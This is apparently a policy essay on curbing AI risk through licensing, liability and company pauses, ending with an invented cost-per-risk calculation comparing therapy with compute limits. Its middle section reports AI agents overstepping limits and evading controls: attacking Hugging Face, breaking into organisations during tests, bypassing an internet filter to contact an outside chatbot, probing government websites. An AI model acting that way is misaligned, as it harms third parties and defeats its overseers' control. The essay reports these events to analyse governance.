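Licensing would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. It is more flexible than a fixed limit because regulators can consider what a system does as well as its size. But regulators would need a reliable way to recognise a dangerous system, and even the companies don't have one. Regulators could refuse every licence until the developer proved that its system was safe. With present knowledge, that might amount to a ban, and companies would oppose it as they would a ban.

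Liability would let victims sue the developer that harmed them, or the cloud company that rented it the computers. This would give careless companies a reason to spend more on safety, but it works badly for the largest disasters, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only the $1 trillion it has, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents if insurers could work out what to charge.

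### How fast companies changed course in 2026

Rules can change what companies do before they take effect. China's restrictions on humanlike AI services began on 15 July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that both companies were already preparing to switch features off. But the companies could do without these features, and the rules did not limit their ability to train more powerful models.

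Accidents also changed developers' behaviour quickly. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it took a two-week break from some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 3 September, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

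Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It released a new model the day after publishing that report.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that within five days the company had stopped other training of its most capable models and any testing or use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional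 safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Better mental health care or education could not have changed these companies' behaviour within a week. The people who ordered the pauses had the same personalities, education and beliefs about AI as a month before, but they had learned something alarming about a particular system. None of the companies gave up its larger goal. On 6 September, between its two pauses, OpenAI repeated its aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

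The pauses whose length is known lasted weeks. They were voluntary, so the companies could end them at any time, and rivals kept working. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A law would be harder to drop than a pledge, but the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is not legally enforceable.

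Incidents may therefore do most good by creating a brief period in which politicians are willing to act. Todd recommends planning an international slowdown in advance, including how countries would check on one another, so that the plan is ready when that period comes. He argues that even one extra year could greatly reduce the risk if it came just as AI began to speed up its own development.

### What would a fall in risk cost?

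One way to compare a social programme with a direct measure is to calculate

cost per percentage point = programme cost / fall in risk attributed to it

For a social programme, suppose that

fall in risk = R·c·k·q

where R is the risk without the programme, c is the cut in the willing share, k is the part of that cut that remains after other people take over the work, and q is the chance that the programme takes effect in time. This assumes that the risk falls in proportion to the number of willing actors, which favours the programme.

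A hypothetical $10 billion expansion of therapy, with R at 10%, c at 1%, k at 25% and q at 50%, would lower the risk by 0.0125 percentage points, so lowering it by a whole point would cost $800 billion. These numbers are all invented, so the calculation is useful only for showing which of them matters most.

| Number | Value used | Range that seems possible | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
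| Programme cost | $10 billion | $5–20 billion | 4 |
| Risk without the programme, R | 10% | 1–50% | 50 |
| Cut in the willing share, c | 1% | 0.001–5%, or an increase | 5,000, with the direction unknown |
| Part left after replacement, k | 25% | 10–100% | 10 |
| Chance of being in time, q | 50% | 10–90% | 9 |

The cost depends mostly on c, the unknown cut in the share of people willing to build dangerous AI. Each percentage point of reduction costs $160 billion if c is 5%, but $800 trillion if c is 0.001%. If therapy helps more founders succeed than it persuades to stop, the spending would increase the risk.

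Suppose $1 billion spent on ways to verify limits on computing creates a 2% chance that governments adopt a limit that works, and that such a limit would cut the 10% risk by a fifth. The risk then falls by 0.04 percentage points on average, at $25 billion per point. To match that, the therapy programme would have to cut the willing share by 32%. But if the money created only a 0.05% chance of a working limit, each point would cost $1 trillion and therapy would look slightly better. R appears in both calculations, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on the comparison, which depends on whether therapy changes builders and whether governments would act.

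The formula also counts the whole cost of therapy as spending to reduce AI risk, although patients benefit whether or not that risk falls. Before England expanded therapy, the economist Richard Layard argued that the expansion would pay for itself because recovered patients would return to work, pay taxes and claim fewer benefits. Longer schooling raises wages and reduces crime, and peace prevents deaths in war. If those benefits cover a programme's cost, a government can justify it without any effect on AI and spend a separate, much smaller budget on measures aimed at AI itself.
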